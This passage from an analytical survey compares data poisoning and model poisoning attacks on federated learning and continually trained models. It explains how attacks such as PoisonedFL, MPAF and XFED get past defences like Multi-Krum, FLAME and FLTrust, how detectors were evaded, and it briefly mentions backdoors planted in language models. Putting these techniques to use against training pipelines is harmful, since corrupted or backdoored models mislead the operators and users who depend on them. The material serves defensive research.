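Because the inputs cannot be negative, a single example never pushes one parameter up and the other down, but a pair of examples can. Suppose both parameters are 2. The input (1, 0) with a rating of 10 gives the gradient (−8, 0), and the input (0, 1) with a rating of 0 gives (0, 2). Their average, (−4, 1), raises the first parameter and lowers the second. But no mixture of valid examples can make any entry of the average gradient less than −8 or greater than 4. Several examples together can often match the direction of a malicious gradient, but they cannot always match its size.

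To poison a deep network through its training data, an attacker needs only one gradient that does enough damage. Whether valid examples can produce such a gradient depends on the model and the training algorithm. Being able to produce any gradient would require many more poison images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image network had 2.7 million parameters. The attacker would need about 880 poison images just to have as many numbers to choose as the network has parameters, and even then some gradients might be impossible to produce.

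### A setting where data can do as much

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that data poisoning can match gradient attacks under certain conditions. They study personalised federated learning, where each client keeps a model of its own alongside the shared one. Write $\phi_i$ for the personal model of client $i$, $D_i$ for its data and $\theta$ for the global model. With the commonest choice of penalty, training minimises

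$$\sum_i L_i(\phi_i; D_i) + \lambda\sum_i \lVert\theta-\phi_i\rVert^2$$

The first sum fits each personal model to its owner's data. The second pulls the personal models and the global model together, with a strength set by $\lambda$. In each round, every client sends the server the gradient of its penalty with respect to $\theta$, which is $2\lambda(\theta-\phi_i)$, and the server moves $\theta$ against the sum of these gradients. A gradient attacker can send any vector instead, whereas a data poisoner follows the protocol and fabricates only its data.

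The theorem concerns an attacker that wants to bring the global model to a target $\theta^*$. If it can do so with gradients that settle down to a fixed value, then for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$ some dataset brings the trained global model within $\varepsilon$ of the same target. The reverse also holds. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Every client's loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.
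- The server's learning rate is constant.
- The penalty is the squared distance between the two models, the plain distance, or a smoothed version of the plain distance.
- The system has a property called local PAC* learning, from "probably approximately correct". Whatever model a client prefers, and whatever data the others supply, the client can get a personal model as close to its preference as it likes, with high probability, by labelling enough examples accordingly.

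Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have the last property.

The idea of the proof is to go from gradients to a personal model and from there to data. Take $\lambda=1$ and one parameter, and suppose nine honest clients have so much data that their personal models stay at 2. The attacker wants the global model at 5. There, the honest clients' slopes add up to 9 × 2 × (5 − 2) = 54, so a gradient attacker can hold the model at 5 by sending −54 every round. A client that follows the protocol with a personal model of $\phi$ sends 2(5 − $\phi$), which equals −54 when $\phi$ is 32. The attacker can therefore get the same result with a personal model of 32, and by the PAC* property it can get that model by labelling enough examples as a model of 32 would. In general, if the attacker's gradients settle at $g$, it needs the personal model

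$$\phi = \theta^* - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

The theorem depends on the PAC* property. It would not apply to the earlier example of ten clients and a predicted rating, because ratings stopped at 10 and no valid data could have taught a client's model the value 32. It does apply to linear regression, because the answers can be any numbers. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove PAC* learning using a property that deep networks generally lack. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's parameters but not its outputs, so data cannot single out one set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theory still covers a deep network if training changes only its last layer.

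The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists. To construct it, the attacker has to know $g$, which depends on data it has never seen. Farhadkhani and colleagues' attacker finds $g$ in each round by estimating the honest clients' total from the last two global models, using the subtraction described earlier, and then calculating the gradient that would take the model to the target. This requires the learning rates and the global models, so their practical data poisoning attack relied on white-box observation, and an attacker who supplied data without seeing the model would have to guess $g$.

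The experiments used handwritten digits, with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the model to read every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. The gradient attack worked when the penalty was the squared distance between a client's personal model and the global one. It failed when the penalty was the plain distance, because a client's slope then can't exceed $\lambda$ in size, however far apart the two models are. Like clipping, the plain-distance penalty limited how much the attacker could change the global model but not what it could see.

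They then turned the successful attack into data poisoning. With only 2,000 poisoned images against 60,000 honest ones, the trained model relabelled the digits as the attacker wanted. But the poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range, and each was labelled with a set of probabilities instead of a single class. Training also converged slowly, so they started it close to the poisoned solution they expected. In a test with one attacker and only two honest clients, the attack needed roughly 100,000 images when they kept the pixels within the normal range. On CIFAR-10, they attacked just the last layer and submitted inputs to that layer instead of images, which they acknowledge is not quite data poisoning.

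Farhadkhani and colleagues disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues and conclude that gradient attacks are a realistic threat, because people can carry them out by misreporting data. They also use the theorem to extend known limits on defences to data poisoning. If $F$ of $N$ users are malicious, no learning algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest users' average stays below $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With ten malicious users out of 100, this bound is one ninth of that disagreement. These conclusions are strongest for simple models trained on what people choose to report, such as recommendation systems. The experiments give much less reason to expect them to hold for a deep network that accepts only ordinary pictures.

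### Images that imitate a malicious gradient

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) directly compares gradient attackers with data poisoners on deep networks. Both have the same information and can act at every training step.

Their attacker knows the parameters at every step, the training algorithm and the aggregation rule. It can't see the honest examples in the current batch, but it has a dataset of its own from the same source. At each step it adds fresh poison to the batch, making up between 1% and 48% of the total. The attack runs as follows:

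1. The attacker uses its own data to estimate the honest gradients.
2. It calculates a malicious gradient from them.
3. The gradient attacker sends this gradient. The data poisoner takes some images and adjusts their pixels until training on them would produce a gradient as close to it as possible.

Step 3 adapts a privacy attack that reconstructs a training image from the gradient it produced. A matching image must exist in the privacy attack, but one may not exist for a malicious gradient, because that gradient did not come from any image.

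Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. The reversal attack flips the direction of the batch's average gradient, so that training increases the error. The stalling attack makes the average perpendicular to the honest one. Little is Enough shifts the honest average by a multiple of the normal spread, so that the malicious gradient still looks plausible. The table shows the best accuracy that a convolutional network reached on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The operator used plain averaging and Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each step. Without an attack, the network reached 67.1%.

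| Attack | Gradient sent, 1% malicious | Images sent, 1% malicious | Gradient sent, 20% malicious | Images sent, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 10.0% | 66.4% | 10.0% | 61.2% |
| Stalling | 9.9% | 66.4% | 10.1% | 62.5% |
| Little is Enough | 10.2% | 66.3% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

The attackers saw the same things, so the difference in damage comes from write access. The attack with write access made the model useless, while the poisoned images left it nearly unharmed but slowed training. With 20% poison from the reversal attack, the network took 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of four.

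The result was different with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale the steps, so a bad step can throw the model far off course. With 1% of valid images made for Little is Enough, training broke down completely in three of four runs. At 1% poison, the reversal and stalling attacks still did little more than slow training. Little is Enough also got past a version of Krum that averages many selected gradients. With 5% poison, the server kept 91% of the malicious images' gradients, and the network's accuracy fell sharply.

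The attack worked best when pixels could take any value, less well when they were limited to normal values, and worst when every image had to stay close to a real one. It was also far less successful against a small vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and needed more poison there.

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that data poisoning can be as severe as a gradient attack but succeeds less often. But their data poisoner could inspect the parameters before every step and submit new images in response, which an outside data supplier can't do. The researchers left testing with a surrogate model for future work, so the result doesn't show that a supplier who can't see the parameters could wreck a network with 1% of the data.

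### Changing what the attacker sees

In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) gave two attackers the same write access to an unusual federated learning system but different knowledge of it. The system's clients keep adjusting the model after deployment, using incoming unlabelled pictures, and the server combines their adjustments. Without labels, a client typically trains the model to be more confident in its own guesses. An attacker can disrupt this training by feeding altered pictures to its own client.

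Iftee and colleagues compared white-box and grey-box attackers using eight ways of designing altered images on two datasets of deliberately degraded images, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which makes 16 comparisons. Five of ten clients were malicious, and each altered half of its images. The white-box attacker had the running model's parameters, the honest clients' images and the gradients they used, while the grey-box attacker had only a surrogate model and its own clean images.

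The most damaging attack design on CIFAR-10-C made the model spread its confidence evenly over the wrong answers. It lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 73.5% with white-box access and to 74.1% with grey-box access. On CIFAR-100-C, the same design lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 55.6% with white-box access and to 55.2% with grey-box access, so the less informed grey-box attacker did slightly more damage.

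Iftee and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that white-box attacks consistently did more harm. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the two attackers' results differed by at most 0.7 percentage points, and the grey-box attacker did more damage in four of these. In the remaining comparison, the grey-box attacker did 2.4 points more damage. One of the white-box averages also does not match the two numbers it should summarise, which may be a misprint. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small could easily be chance.

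The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of seeing the parameters. The white-box attacker received the honest clients' pictures and gradients as well. And it is unclear how blind the grey-box attacker was. The appendix describes it as unable to observe the running model's parameters, but the threat model lets it receive the global model that the server broadcasts, and it builds its surrogate from past global models:

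$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(\hat\Delta_{\text{others}} + \Delta_a)$$

An attacker that can calculate this already knows $\theta_t$. The small gap suggests that a client with the global model gains little from also seeing the other clients' data and gradients. The gap is weak evidence about a client that has never seen the model.

The clearest contrast for data poisoners still comes from centralized training, where Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the bullseye polytope attack was about ten times as successful when the attacker knew the operator's feature extractor. In that comparison, however, the architecture differed as well as the parameters.

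Under the ordinary protocol, clients rarely have to write updates for a model they can't see, but a server could create this situation by hiding the parameters from them. Such a client could still wreck an unprotected model by sending huge random values. Planting a backdoor would be much harder, and a surrogate would help the client less than it helps a data supplier. Different networks can take the same poisoned picture as input, so a picture made using a surrogate can also work on the real model. An update, however, changes particular parameters, which may play different roles in the two models. If the surrogate uses its third neuron to detect stripes and the real model uses its seventh, changing the third neuron's connections alters something else in the real model.

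### Observation and write access together

The table sorts the results by what the attacker could see and what it could change. Experiments in different cells mostly had different goals and models, so only a comparison within one study, such as the one by Bouaziz and colleagues in the top row, measures the effect of the attacker's access.

| | Can change only its examples | Can send any update or gradient |
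|---|---|---|
| Sees the current parameters | Bouaziz and colleagues: with 1% poison, training broke down in three of four runs under plain gradient descent; under Adam, accuracy fell by less than one point. Farhadkhani and colleagues: 2,000 images redirected a simple classifier, but their pixel values were not valid. Iftee and colleagues: accuracy fell from 81.2% to 73.5%, with extra access to honest clients' data. | Bagdasaryan and colleagues: one update planted a backdoor that worked almost 100% of the time. Bouaziz and colleagues: with 1% malicious gradients and plain averaging, accuracy fell to the level of guessing under both training algorithms. |
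| Does not see them | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents planted a simple backdoor in language models. Schwarzschild and colleagues: the best of six natural-looking image attacks succeeded 26% of the time on models trained from scratch. No direct evidence on whether the attack of Bouaziz and colleagues would work with a surrogate. | No direct evidence. In the one-parameter example, the attacker can wreck an unprotected model but misses a chosen value by as much as its guess is wrong. |

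## Learning from the effect of earlier updates

After attacking in one round, a federated client can look for the effect in the next global model it receives and adjust its next update. A supplier whose poison is fixed before training has to wait for the next training run to adjust it.

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. Nine are honest, and their updates cancel out. The tenth is an attacker that wants to raise the parameter. The server averages the updates but discards any above a secret size limit. The attacker first sends +20. The parameter doesn't move, so the attacker concludes that the server discarded the update. It sends +10 in the next round, and again nothing happens. Then it sends +5, and the parameter rises by 0.5. The attacker now knows that the limit lies between 5 and 10.

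Real honest updates don't cancel exactly. If their total varies by 5 from round to round, a rise of 0.5 could easily be chance. The attacker therefore needs a way to distinguish its own effect from everyone else's. It also needs its effects to add up over successive rounds, which did not happen in several earlier attacks.

### Attacks that undo their own work

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, designed an untargeted attack for someone who can add fake clients to the system but can't see any honest client's data or updates. The attacker picks a base model with low accuracy, such as one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends an enlarged update pointing from the global model $\theta_t$ towards the base model $\theta'$:

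$$\Delta = \lambda(\theta' - \theta_t)$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number. Cao and Gong report that the attack significantly lowered accuracy even when the server clipped the updates. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) calls it the simplest attack of its kind, requiring the least knowledge and ability.

In MPAF, the fake clients use the current global model to choose the direction of each update, but they never check whether their earlier updates had any effect. The direction can also reverse. If the base model's value for a parameter is 3, the fake clients push that parameter up while it is below 3 and down once it has passed 3.

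Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how many parameters each fake client pushed in the opposite direction from the round before. They attacked a model that recognizes handwritten digits, on a server that used a trimmed mean. With MPAF, each fake client reversed more than 35% of the parameters in every round. They also tested the attack by Fang and colleagues, which pushes each parameter against the direction honest clients would move it. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, this attack reversed only about 10% of its pushes each round, and the model's error was high. The rate later climbed above 40%, and the model recovered. Honest updates probably change direction more often once the model has learned the main patterns, and this attack reverses whenever they do.

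Frequent reversals in direction reduce how far an attacker can move a parameter. Suppose an attacker pushes a parameter 100 times by the same amount, and each push has a fixed chance of reversing the previous direction. The parameter typically ends up about 12 pushes from where it started if that chance is 40%, and about 30 if it is 10%. If the pushes never reverse, it ends up 100 pushes away. This calculation leaves out the honest clients, who tend to pull the parameter back.

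### A fixed direction and a test of progress

Xie and colleagues designed an attack, PoisonedFL, that never reverses. Before it begins, the attacker in effect tosses a coin for each parameter to decide whether to push it up or down. The results form a list $s$ of +1s and −1s, which stays the same throughout training. In round $t$, every selected fake client sends

$$\Delta_t = k_t \odot s$$

where $k_t$ contains the size of the push for each parameter, and $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Only the sizes change from round to round.

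Moving a network's parameters far enough in any random direction ruins the model, so the direction doesn't have to be harmful in itself. When Xie and colleagues tried six random directions against one defence on CIFAR-10, the model's final error was between 80% and 87% each time. A random direction is enough for an untargeted attack, but it would not plant a chosen backdoor.

The attacker uses the past global models to decide how much to change each parameter. It subtracts an estimate of its own contribution from the last change in the global model to approximate the honest updates. The result is rough because the attacker doesn't know how much of its last update the server used. The attacker then makes its largest changes to the parameters that the honest clients are changing most, so that its updates resemble theirs.

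It also tests whether its updates are getting through. It compares the global model with the one from some rounds earlier and counts the parameters that have moved in the direction given by $s$. If the server has discarded all the malicious updates, the movement has nothing to do with the coin tosses, and each parameter has an even chance of matching. In a model with $d$ parameters, the number of matches $X$ then follows a binomial distribution:

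$$X \sim \text{Bin}\big(d, \tfrac12\big), \qquad \text{mean } \frac d2, \quad \text{standard deviation } \frac{\sqrt d}{2}$$

With a million parameters, the expected number of matches by chance is 500,000, with a standard deviation of about 500. A count above roughly 501,200 would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 tests. If the count is below this threshold, the attacker concludes that the server has been filtering out its updates and makes its next ones smaller.

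This test lets the attacker recognise a small effect among the honest updates. In a one-parameter model, a match could easily be chance, but in a large model the attacker can distinguish a match rate of just 50.12% from the 50% expected by chance. The attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule or anything about the honest clients. The test shows whether the malicious updates influenced the model, but not how much damage they did.

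### How much damage PoisonedFL did

Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was fake. The server selected a tenth of all clients per round. Some fake clients would therefore take part in practically every round, so the attacker would see nearly every global model. The attacker did not know the aggregation rule and saw no genuine client's data or updates.

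Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets: two of handwriting, one of clothing images, one of customer purchases, and CIFAR-10. The server used either plain averaging or one of eight defences, giving 45 combinations of dataset and server rule. The attack raised the model's error by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 combinations the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse. In the version published at a conference in 2025, they still claim that the attack breaks all eight defences.

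The table gives the error rates for MNIST, one of the handwriting datasets, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several selected updates. FLAME groups the clients' models by direction and filters out suspicious groups. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble an update the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. In the attack by Fang and colleagues, the attacker had access to every honest update and the aggregation rule.

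| Rule | No attack | Fang and colleagues | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.1% | 13.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Norm-bounding | 2.3% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 88.6% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 88.7% |

Across five datasets and eight defences, PoisonedFL did more damage than any of seven earlier attacks in 32 of the 40 combinations, although five of those attacks could see every honest update. It did less damage than one of them in two combinations. The smallest increase in error was on the purchase data under FLAME, from 12.3% to 28.1%.

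In a supplement to the published version, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain how the malicious updates got past the filters. On the purchase data, Multi-Krum accepted about 32% of the malicious updates and FLAME about 44%. FLTrust gave malicious and honest updates almost the same average weight. FLDetector, another of the eight defences, flags clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. It classified all the fake clients as honest because their updates were consistent.

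Another experiment suggests that feedback mattered mainly against defenses that can reject a whole update. Xie and colleagues replaced the adjustable size of the updates with a fixed, very large one. The simplified attack worked about as well as the full attack against the median, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding, but much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, the two that can reject a whole update. Under the first three rules, even an oversized update shifts the result a little in the same direction every round, so the attacker gains little from watching the model. If the rule can discard an update, the attacker needs to learn what size will get through. The simplified attack still used past models to choose which parameters to push hardest, so the test did not remove all feedback.

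One of the earlier attacks comes closer to the case of a blind attacker with full write access. Its fake clients ignored the global model and sent large random values. When the server used plain averaging, they raised the error to between 90% and 99% on all five datasets, but they had little effect in most tests where the server used a defence.

The share of fake clients also affected the results. On CIFAR-10, one fake client for every 20 genuine ones was enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. A model reduced to guessing is easy to notice. Xie and colleagues expect the operator to abandon it eventually, which they count as a success for the attacker. But an operator that checks accuracy throughout training could instead stop and return to an earlier model.

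### Attackers that do not communicate

PoisonedFL's fake clients share one controller, which chooses $s$ and combines what they observe. The compromised devices in *XFED* work alone. Each one adds a perturbation to its honest result $\varphi$ and sends

$$\varphi_{\text{mal}} = \varphi + \mu\psi, \qquad \psi = -\frac{\varphi}{\lVert\varphi\rVert}$$

so the perturbation $\psi$ points directly away from the honest result. A second version uses only the signs of $\varphi$ and usually does less damage. To set the size $\mu$, the device takes the typical change between successive global models and adds an allowance for how much the changes vary. *XFED* argues that, after enough rounds, honest local models differ from one another by about as much as successive global models do. A perturbation of roughly this size should therefore look normal to the server.

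The paper calls $\varphi$ an update, but its formulas define it as the client's complete local model. Taken literally, these formulas make the attack shrink every parameter towards zero. All local models start from the same global model, so clients following the formulas would push it in nearly the same direction without communicating. Unlike attackers using PoisonedFL, they don't test whether their earlier updates had any effect.

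*XFED* also retested PoisonedFL and found it much weaker than Xie and colleagues had. The table compares how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on CIFAR-10 in the two sets of experiments. The last column shows the loss from the stronger version of the *XFED* attack.

| Rule | PoisonedFL, tested by Xie and colleagues | PoisonedFL, tested in *XFED* | *XFED*'s own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
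| Median | 55.5 | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.3 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.3 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 42.6 | 8.9 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 54.0 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

The length of training may explain part of the difference. Xie and colleagues trained for 10,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, while *XFED* trained for about 250. An attack that accumulates small pushes, and needs several rounds to test whether a size works, has much less time in a short run. But the experiments also used different networks and divided the data differently. *XFED* used 50 clients that all took part in every round, while Xie and colleagues sampled from more than a thousand. Neither paper varied these conditions one at a time to find the cause.

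*XFED* reports that its stronger attack outperformed the others by a wide margin in almost all cases, including a simulation with 50,000 clients, but its figures for that simulation are more mixed. Against FLAME, the attack reduced accuracy by 68 points, compared with 6 for PoisonedFL. But at least one earlier attack did more damage than *XFED*'s against the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. The server selected only 500 clients per round, so a client that received the global model only in rounds when it was selected would have seen about one in 100 of the models. *XFED* avoids this problem by describing a server that broadcasts every global model to every client.

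### Practising on a simulated system

An attacker that learns only by trying updates on the real system has few chances to experiment. Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, let it practise on a simulation first. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The attack has three phases, all of which take place while the real training is under way:

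1. The malicious clients behave honestly and collect global models. They use the differences between these models to reconstruct images resembling the other clients' data, then clean up the results with a separate network.
2. They build a simulated server and simulated honest clients that train on the reconstructed images and the attackers' own data. A reinforcement-learning program practises attacking this system and learns a policy, a rule that chooses an update according to the state of the global model.
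3. The malicious clients apply the policy to the real system, and can keep improving it as they collect more models.

The reward for each attack step is the increase in the model's loss $f$ before the attacker's next chance to act. Over $H$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1}\big(f(\theta_{\tau+1})-f(\theta_\tau)\big) = f(\theta_H)-f(\theta_0)$$

The program therefore maximises the damage at the end, and can choose an update that does little damage at first if it makes later ones more effective. Many earlier attacks maximised the damage in each round separately.

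Li and colleagues report that their attack consistently did more damage than the earlier ones they tested, even when they trained the policy only on the attackers' own data, though the reconstructed images made it stronger. Their attacker needs much more information than PoisonedFL's, because it must know the aggregation rule, the server's learning rate and the number of clients to build the simulation. It must also decide how long to observe, since a longer first phase makes the simulation more accurate but leaves fewer rounds in which to attack.

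*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* applies the same approach to backdoors, using a simulator built from the attacker's own data and common knowledge about the system. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a program to adapt quickly to new situations.

### Defences that adapt

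A defender can try to detect PoisonedFL by its fixed direction. Xie and colleagues tested a detector that counts how many entries in a client's update change sign between rounds and flags clients with unusually few changes. It reliably caught the original attack. But when each fake client randomly flipped the signs of a small share of its entries, the attack evaded the detector and still damaged the model. A second detector looked for clients with nearly identical updates. Adding random noise to the fake updates defeated it, even though the server knew how many fake clients there were.

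They also tried shrinking the model's total movement since the start of training to a set length. This lowered the error, but the error was still high because the model still moved in the attacker's direction.

Both detectors need to examine individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. The first also has to follow the same client from round to round, which is difficult when the server rarely selects a client twice. To give FLDetector enough information, Xie and colleagues had every client take part for 300 rounds.

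*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2023) trains a defence against simulated attackers that use reinforcement learning. It treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds. The defender learns how to set several existing defences, such as how strictly to filter, rather than inventing new ones. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) develops this into a defence that also keeps adapting during real training, and reports strong results against model poisoning and backdoor attacks whose type the server doesn't know in advance.

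According to the 2023 report, a defence that can withstand the strong reinforcement-learning attacks can potentially withstand weaker ones too. But a defence can perform well against some attacks and miss another that behaves differently, as FLDetector does. A defence trained in simulation may have similar gaps if the simulated attackers never try a strategy like PoisonedFL's.

The evidence on FLTrust conflicts. *XFED* found FLTrust the most consistent defence across the attacks tested, even with 30% malicious clients, but PoisonedFL defeated it on all five datasets in Xie and colleagues' experiments. FLTrust's protection also depends on how representative the server's clean data is. When *XFED* made the mix of classes in that data less representative, the accuracy of a model trained on purchase records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. Where no clean data is available, *XFED* recommends Multi-Krum,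 provided that fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

### Centralized models that keep learning

Some centralized models also change continually. A recommendation system, for example, may train on users' feedback as it arrives. An outsider can then submit data and use the system's new outputs to choose the next submission.

For a simple model, the outputs can be enough. Suppose a website displays the average of 90 honest ratings, which is 5. An attacker submits ten 10s, and the displayed average rises to 5.5. If nobody else has voted in the meantime, the attacker can calculate the hidden number of ratings $n$:

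$$\frac{5n + 100}{n + 10} = 5.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 90$$

It can then work out that 50 more 10s will bring the average to exactly 7.

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies a more powerful attacker that can see a neural network's current parameters and alter each batch of training data in response. An ordinary attacker with this access tries to lower accuracy with every batch, and an operator who monitors accuracy may notice the decline and stop training. The paper's attacker first prepares the model so that a later batch will do most of the damage at once.

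As with Geiping and colleagues' altered pictures, the effect of a training step depends on the inner product of two gradients, here the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ of the model's loss on test data and the gradient $g$ that the later batch produces. Normally $\nabla L(\theta)\cdot g$ is positive, so training on the later batch lowers the loss. The attacker alters the earlier batches to move the parameters to a point where the product is strongly negative. The attacker also makes the altered batches train the model much as clean ones would, so accuracy hardly changes before the later batch. Training on the later batch then raises the loss sharply, even if that batch is entirely clean.

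In a test on a CIFAR-10 model after 20,000 clean training steps, one ordinary poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. In another run, the attacker altered the data for 1,000 steps while accuracy stayed near its earlier level. A single clean batch then lowered it from 82.1% to 27.7%. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) states that this attack differs from ordinary poisoning mainly because it can react to the model's state. It adds that spreading the effect over many steps avoids conspicuous changes to the data.

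Pang and colleagues point out that the altered images made up only about 5% of all the training data. But during those 1,000 steps, the attacker controlled every image in every batch. The attacker also used the later batch in its calculations before the model had trained on it. Someone who contributes a few examples to a public service would have neither advantage, unless they could supply the later batch.

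Such a contributor would usually see only the service's outputs. It could check whether accuracy had fallen after each submission, but it could not calculate either gradient directly. To estimate the gradients, it would need a surrogate model, which it would have to revise each time the operator updated the real one.

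## How much of the model deployed federated systems expose

The federated attackers described so far receive the current global model often enough to use it. In a deployed system, an attacker must first control some clients and then wait for the server to select them. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include two Google researchers, argue that few attackers have the resources to do this on a useful scale, so they consider only the no-box data poisoner and the white-box model poisoner practical.

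### The cost of reading the model

A phone that takes part in federated learning holds two models. The app uses one to make predictions, and the training program updates the other when the server selects the phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that an attacker learns nothing about the model in training by querying the app. This may be too strong, because the app's model could be an earlier version of the one in training, which an attacker could use as a surrogate. The attacker still has to break into the training program on a selected phone to read the current parameters.

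By one estimate, an attacker can buy a phone for about $25 and then remove its built-in restrictions. But a handful of phones would almost never receive the model, because the server selects so few clients per round. Some papers assume an attacker who controls 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. An attacker could instead rent devices that criminals have already hijacked, or exploit a popular app to infect its users' phones. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and checks on the phone's integrity, and rewrite the malicious code whenever the app or the training program changed. A team with these skills could make money more directly from stolen passwords or bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach a tenth of the clients or more, but would probably control the server too.

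Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore limit the model poisoner to about 0.01% of clients. They allow the data poisoner 0.1%, because it only has to change a phone's data, not its software. For Gboard, these limits would be 100,000 and a million phones. At $25 each, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million. The percentages come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of real attacks.

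### What such small attackers achieved

They tested these limits with untargeted attacks in three simulated cross-device systems. One used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,400 people, with each person's data split among ten clients. Another used CIFAR-10, and the third used a set of purchase records. The table gives the model's accuracy under plain averaging.

| Data | Clients | Selected per round | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
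|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchases | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction and conflict with its results for handwriting, where data poisoning lowers accuracy by about 5 points from 82.3% and model poisoning lowers it by about 2. It is also unclear how the researchers simulated the smallest share of attackers, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

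The small losses under plain averaging are also misleading because accuracy is measured at its highest point in any round, including rounds before the attack. The model poisoner sends an enormous update, and Shejwalkar and colleagues state that one such update ruins the model and prevents any further learning. In the handwriting test, with three malicious clients among 34,000, the server would select at least one of them during training in about nine runs out of ten. An operator could achieve the reported accuracy by saving every version of the model and going back to the best one, but not by letting training continue.

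Cao and Gong raise the related objection that a malicious client that happens to take part near the end of training can spoil the final model. This is also more likely in a large deployment. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention production systems that select up to 5,000 clients per round. At 5,000, an attacker with 0.01% of the clients would take part in about 39% of rounds.

Their results are much more convincing when the server limits the size of updates. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, none of the attacks at these percentages lowered accuracy by more than about one point. This makes sense for norm-bounding, because if honest updates are about as large as the limit, an attacker with 0.01% of the clients contributes only about one ten-thousandth of the total change. This attacker could read the model and knew the limit, but that cannot make up for such a small share.

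In a longer test, 0.1% of clients sent malicious updates over 5,000 rounds. Norm-bounding lost less than 5 points, and the other two rules lost nothing. Norm-bounding needs only slightly more computation than averaging, while Multi-Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of selected clients.

Data poisoners were even easier to contain. For the results in the table, each malicious client had 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples, while an average honest client in the handwriting and CIFAR-10 tests had 20 to 50 examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average a realistic maximum, because phones can process only a limited amount of data in a round. On handwriting and CIFAR-10, data poisoning by up to 1% of clients had a negligible effect even at 1,000 times the average. The researchers recommend capping the number of examples per client as a simple defence.

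These results do not cover backdoors. In a review of earlier work, Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a system with modern defences.

### Knowing the architecture

One of Shejwalkar and colleagues' data poisoning attacks depends on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains on data from the clients it controls. The attacker then relabels each example as the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this on handwriting data, first with a surrogate of the same architecture as the global model and then with a different convolutional network. The attack did less damage when the architectures differed.

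An attacker could learn the architecture by breaking into just one phone, and this knowledge stays valid after the parameters are out of date. The attacker could then poison the data on many other phones without breaking into them.

### Banks and hospitals

A dishonest bank or hospital in a cross-silo system could read the current model without breaking into anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical there because the organisations have signed contracts, professionals maintain their software, and an outsider would have to stay inside one of their systems for much of the training. They point out that large data breaches are usually brief and involve stealing information rather than changing the infrastructure. These obstacles make an attack less likely, but they do not limit what a participant can see, and they give less protection against an employee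 who already runs the training software.

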